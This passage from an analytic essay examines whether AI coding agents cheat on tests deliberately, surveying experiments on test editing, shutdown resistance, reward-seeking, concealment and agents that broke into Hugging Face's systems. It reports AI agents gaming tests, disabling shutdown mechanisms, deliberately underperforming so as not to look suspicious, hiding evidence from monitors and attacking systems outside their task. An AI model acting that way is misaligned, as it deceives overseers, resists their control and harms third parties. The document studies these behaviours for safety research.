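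In one test of the measure, an agent has to reach a goal in a small grid world without falling off a cliff. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal widened from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming at it. For the same reason, we learn little about an agent's goals when it passes tests that almost any program would pass.

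When MacDermott and colleagues instead searched for the utility that best explained the agent's behaviour, the average score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one it had been given. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative, because with flexible enough utilities any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. For a coding agent, it would be better to measure goal-directedness towards outcomes such as the state of the test file.

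### Intention in Markov decision processes

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) and Filip Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, score how far a policy serves a particular event. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. For a state s, let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any policy could produce from there, and let P_π(s) be its probability under the agent's policy. Two quantities follow:

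- The *scope of agency* is σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s), or how much difference the agent could make.
- The *intention quotient* is ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / σ(s), which is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as it can and 0 if it makes it as unlikely as it can.

If the event is a false pass, the coding agent's scope of agency is 1. The quotient is 1 for overwriting the tests and 0 for honest work. We score a whole run by averaging the quotients of its states, weighted by scope of agency, so that states where the agent could make little difference count for little.

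When the scope of agency is low throughout, even a high quotient is weak evidence, so the method generates counterfactual scenarios to analyse alongside the original run. Suppose an agent tried to overwrite a locked test file and succeeded, though the attempt had only a 2% chance of working. Its quotient is 1, but its scope was only 0.02. We can simulate the same task with the file unlocked, where the scope is 1. If the agent overwrites the file there too, the average quotient across the two scenarios, weighted by scope, is 1. If it works honestly, the average is 0.02 / 1.02, or about 0.02, and the original attempt looks more like an accident.

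The result depends on which scenarios we generate. Unlocking the file doesn't distinguish the exploiter from the agent that wants disk space, because both still overwrite it. If we simulate a machine with plenty of free space, the second agent has no reason to run its clean-up command, and its quotient falls to 0. But that scenario gives the agent the outcome it wants without it having to act, so it is the same kind of test as Definition 13.

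### Arguments against ascribing intention

Some critics object to using mental vocabulary for AI systems at all. Ward and colleagues respond to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warned in 2022 against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model produces likely continuations of text.
2. We normally use "intends" for people, who act in a world they share with us and can check their beliefs against it.
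3. Using the word for a language model encourages readers to assume that it has these other abilities.
4. We should therefore avoid the word, or at least not take it literally.

Ward and colleagues answer the third premise. If "intends" means only that a system passes a specified behavioural test, the word implies no more than the test result. This works for readers who keep the definition in mind, but many people who read that an AI "intended to deceive" will never have seen that definition. The first premise is also weaker for a coding agent than for a chatbot. A coding agent runs commands, reads the output and tries something else when a test fails, so it can check at least some of what it writes against the world.

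Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, are more concerned with the quality of the evidence. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. If research on scheming has the same faults, even its most striking examples don't establish that models scheme. The causal definitions partly supply a theory, because they specify in advance what would count as intending an outcome. They don't reduce the reliance on anecdotes, and Ward and colleagues' GPT-4 examples, with one response to each prompt, are open to this criticism.

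A third objection draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is a commitment to a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday works out how to get to the airport, turns down invitations for that day, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. An agent can satisfy Definition 6 without doing anything similar, since it only has to choose its policy for the sake of an outcome. If intention requires commitment, the definition describes having a goal rather than having an intention.

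Ward and colleagues reply that their definition does include commitment, because an agent that chooses a whole policy commits itself to its later decisions. But their models contain only one decision, so the agent has no later chance to reconsider. Suppose two agents set out to overwrite their tests and learn halfway through that honest work would now earn slightly more reward. One recalculates and switches, while the other carries on because it has already decided. This difference is important in Bratman's account, but in a model with one decision the two agents are just following different policies.

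Bratman's theory of intention as commitment mainly concerns intentions for the future, whereas the causal definitions concern the intention with which an agent acts. A student who impulsively cheats on an exam, for example, still cheats in order to pass. Commitment matters more if we want to know whether an agent will return to an exploit after being interrupted.

### What world models add

An agent that overwrites the tests in order to pass needs some representation of how overwriting them leads to passing. Richens and Everitt proved that optimal behaviour across enough interventions almost always determines a causal model. Together with the later result in *General agents contain world models*, this theorem makes it hard to argue that a system could adapt well to a very wide range of changes while encoding nothing about how its environment works.

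But both theorems hold only if an agent adapts well enough, and only experiments can establish whether a particular language model does. They don't apply to a frozen policy that overwrites the tests in every environment. Its behaviour never changes, so we can't infer anything about the environment from it.

Even when we can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, the agent may not reason with it. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that overwrites the tests if the chance of a locked file is below 0.5 and works honestly otherwise. If we know that the rule maximises the chance of a pass, we can infer from the switching point that honest work succeeds half the time. The rule contains that information because the programmer did the calculation, not because the program considers what its actions will achieve.

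A world model doesn't determine a goal either. Two agents can have the same correct model of the test file, the code and the recorded pass, but if one values the pass and the other values working code, only the first will overwrite the tests.

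## Experiments on language models that cheat on tests

A language model that cheats on a test might be an exploiter that wants to pass, a mistaken agent that thinks it is doing the task, or a habitual agent that would do the same whatever the consequences. Since 2025, researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on this question, although few designed their studies to answer it.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

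Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark in which passing the tests conflicts with doing the task. They took problems from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench (short algorithm problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects) and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In some tasks one test expects a wrong answer, and in others two tests require different answers for the same input. They instructed the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

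Correct code always passes in the running example but always fails in these experiments, so an agent with U = 10T writes correct code and accepts the failure, while an agent with U = 10R looks for a shortcut. With one wrong test per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. With contradictory tests on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, 49%.

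Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, but one of their transcripts may not show deliberate exploitation. The researchers had altered a test to assert that two objects were different when they should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why the objects couldn't differ. It disobeyed an instruction not to edit the tests, but it also corrected their planted error. If it edited the test because it believed its code was right, the edit doesn't meet the third condition for deliberate exploitation.

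In the other transcript, a test required one value to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. This code seems to have no use except to satisfy the tests.

Similar cheating rates may therefore come from different mixtures of agents. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing tests (more than 79% of the time). GPT-5 and o3 relied more on other methods, such as writing special code for the exact test inputs. A mistaken agent might well edit a test it thinks is wrong, but it has much less reason to write code that recognises the test.

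### How much the instructions matter

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. With the two least strict prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. With that prompt, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

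This instruction is close to telling an agent that overwriting the tests is not a fix, which should stop a mistaken agent but not an exploiter. GPT-5 responded as we would expect a mistaken agent to, but an exploiter might respond the same way if it took the instruction as a hint about what the grader would reward. o3 still cheated on a third of tasks. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those runs, so they look more like exploitation or habit.

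Cheating stayed above 85% under the second-loosest prompt, which omitted the loosest prompt's instruction to "pass all tests", so that instruction was not the main cause of the cheating.

The prompt's wording mattered less on SWE-bench. GPT-5's cheating rate was 54% with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. In a large project, a model may not notice that a test contradicts the specification, in which case an instruction about flawed tests won't help. It may also notice and cheat anyway, and the cheating rate doesn't show which happened.

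The cheating rate has a similar limitation when the tests are read-only. In that condition, Zhong and colleagues undid any edits to the tests before scoring, which worked particularly well against models like Opus 4.1 that mostly cheat by editing tests. If edits can't affect the score, an exploiter should stop making them, while a habitual agent should continue. But the cheating rate counts only passes, so it would fall even if the agent kept editing. To tell the two apart, we would also have to count attempted edits.

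### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Unclear instructions can also make a model look as if it is protecting itself. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Their behaviour depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. They were also less likely to obey this instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

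*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where Palisade Research had found resistance to shutdown. The team concluded from the model's reasoning that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. The resistance vanished when they told the model that complying with the shutdown took priority.

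The clarification changed what the model had reason to think its developer wanted, but a shutdown would still stop the model and leave the task unfinished. The result is therefore evidence against a desire to keep running strong enough to override clear instructions, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. A better test would guarantee that another program will finish the task, so that a model that resists shutdown only to get the task done would have no reason to resist.

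Unclear or overemphatic prompts don't explain every case of resistance. Fortune (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team saw sabotage for self-preservation drop to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. But it also reported that when researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used prompts without such emphasis, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model, one it had a good history with, in 99.7% of trials.

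### Changing what a model thinks the grader rewards

A sentence in a prompt is a weak intervention if the model doesn't believe it or takes it as a sign that it is being tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to avoid both problems by changing the model's beliefs through training. They train two copies of a model a little further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implies that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

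Both copies then face a task they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this experiment on checkpoints of o3, versions of the model saved during training.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
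| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An agent acting from habit would break the promise equally often in both columns. An agent trying to please its developers would break it more often in the second column, because the leadership prefers completion there. The late checkpoint broke it more often in the first, so neither habit nor a sincere attempt to do what the developers want can explain most of its behaviour. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a language model can act for the sake of its score.

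Two further comparisons support this. Later checkpoints again tended to side more with the grader when the documents described trivial matters of coding style. When the documents set users against the leadership and left the grader out, the gap changed little over training, so o3 did not simply become more responsive to its documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to hack its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

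The results apply to o3 checkpoints without safety training, not to the released model. The documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint had before reading the documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient.

Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Definition 6 counts both as intending the reward. This difference matters to developers because the second model has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect it.

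Telling a model that hacking is allowed can also change what it learns. Training models on overt reward hacking increases bad behaviour elsewhere, according to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), among others, cited by Højmark and colleagues. *Inoculation prompting*, which asks for or permits the hack in the training prompt, partly prevents this. The permitted hack is the same act as the forbidden one and can earn the same reward. If training only strengthened a habit of performing that act, permission should not affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. The fact that it does suggests the model also learns something about what it is permitted to do, but it doesn't establish what the model intended in any particular run.

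### When a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, changed a model's internal state instead of its instructions or beliefs. They used everyday stories with no examples of hacking to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. In all three models they studied, this "task badness" signal rose as failures accumulated. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less.

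A calculating exploiter would show the same pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that models cheat out of something like desperation. Suppose overwriting the tests is worth 6 after subtracting effort and an expected penalty of 3, and honest work is worth 10p − 2, where p is the agent's estimate of its chance of solving the problem. At p = 0.9, honest work is worth 7, so the agent does it. If repeated failures reduce p to 0.5, honest work is worth only 3, so the agent cheats.

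Subtracting more of the signal made the agent interpret failing tests as passing. For an exploiter, this is much like a guaranteed pass, since it now thinks it has what it wanted. But the agent may also think its code works, so a mistaken agent would have no reason to change the tests either.

The signal also means different things in different models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so it seems to track failure more than a decision to cheat.

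### What models write while they cheat

Models sometimes state a motive outright in their written reasoning. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked an o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but the model could also see from the prompt that a grader rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would ignore the user and satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues say that they picked their examples selectively, so we can't infer from them how common such reasoning is.

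The overall figures from Højmark and colleagues are more useful. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a model acted for the grader without writing about it. The researchers add that even when a model reasons about the grader, its reasoning often doesn't clearly lead to its actions. That is why they prefer to change a model's belief and measure the effect.

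When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit, the omission is more informative if the exploit is complicated. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied models that could use clues to answer questions. If a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. Replacing a test file takes one command and little thought, so we learn little if a model does it without comment. It would be more surprising if a model planned a long and complicated exploit without any trace of it in its reasoning.

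A model may also write a justification that sounds innocent. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated value. The model made the test pass and wrote that it was preserving "backward compatibility". A monitoring model accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. If the model still chose the outdated value after the altered test was removed, its concern for compatibility would look sincere.

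### Asking the model afterwards

Developers can also ask a model whether its solution was what the user wanted. If the model says no, it can recognise the violation when asked, but it may not have done so while working. Shkolnikov's experiment on secret choices showed that a model readily reports an earlier state that never existed.

One control is to show the same solution to a fresh copy of the model that did none of the work. If the copy gives the same answer, the original's answer may reflect only a general ability to judge solutions. Asking the model before it submits is more informative. If it says that the solution breaks the rules and then submits it anyway, it had the relevant knowledge when it acted. However, the question itself may make the model behave better.

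An exploiter also has a reason to give whatever answer it thinks will earn approval. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognised their setup as a test and sided with users because it thought graders would reward this. To improve its score, a model like that could also say it regrets cheating.

### Concealment

An agent that hides its method probably expects somebody to object. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that mistakenly thought it was allowed to use the answers would have no reason to hide that it had, and a simple habit of copying answers would not explain the worse solution either.

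METR (2026) provides less selective evidence. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so an agent could also meet it by mistake.

How METR treats these runs greatly affects its main measure of ability, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

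| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. The evaluation did not vary the wording or guarantee any outcome, so we can't determine from it why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

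METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR took some reassurance from how overt the bad behaviour was, since more dangerous tendencies would probably also have come to light. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems might be *more* worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Finding no concealment is therefore weak evidence of innocence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

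### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers, as one might assume.

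Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote. The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
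| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so these counts don't show which mattered more. The models also picked a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for around 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. METR cautions that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts for something other than finding a solution. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

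The agents' circumstances are better evidence. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also worked out how to produce the strings that the benchmark accepts as proof of success, so in effect they already had the answers, but they kept going. By the logic of Definition 13, having the answers was not by itself a sufficient reason for what they were doing.

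The agents thought they had no way to get those answers accepted, because they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed without doing the task. An observer who knew only the real scoring rules might wrongly conclude from the agents' persistence that they didn't care about passing.

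In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged their actions were out of scope. They found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious.

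It is less clear that each agent cared only about its own score. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but might help others pass. An agent with utility U = 10R, where R is whether it passes, would do this only if it had little chance of passing anyway. Many of the volunteers thought that the scorer would disqualify them, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Their sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of concern for others. But agents also often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task, which would be unexpected if each cared only about its own score.

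The agents' attempts at concealment also appear to have been aimed at the scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer, although no scorer was reading the records. Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, and they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which described their plans openly.

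The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as tests, and the investigators might have missed subtler tampering.

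An experiment could test the motive more directly by giving similar agents the scorer's code in a closed environment and checking whether they still looked for a way out. If they did, obtaining solutions might also be one of their goals. As with Louis's two intended victims, we might have to guarantee both outcomes before the agents stopped.

### The missing guarantee

None of these studies tests whether a model still cheats on an unfinished task after being told it will pass whatever it does. In the closest experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave models impossible tasks and let them end the run by submitting a message asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

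How we interpret this depends on what the models thought the message would earn. If an exploiter expects the message to count as a failure, sending it is worth 0 and cheating is worth 9, so it should keep cheating. If the exploiter expects the message to count as a pass, sending it is worth 10, so it should stop cheating. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure this expectation. The message also let a model leave early. Otherwise, the model had to keep responding to failed tests, so some models may have cheated partly to get out of that loop.

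A researcher could run the missing test on the same benchmark. One group of agents would be told that the system will record a pass for any submission, but that the code still doesn't meet the specification. A control group would receive a similar message without the guarantee of a pass. If each group attempted the benchmark's 349 SWE-bench tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference in cheating rates would be about 7 percentage points.

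The agents might not believe such a strange promise. Researchers could get around this by using Højmark and colleagues' method to train one copy of a model on documents implying that the grader passes every submission, and another on documents implying that the grader runs the tests. If only the second copy cheated, that would be good evidence that it cheated in order to pass.
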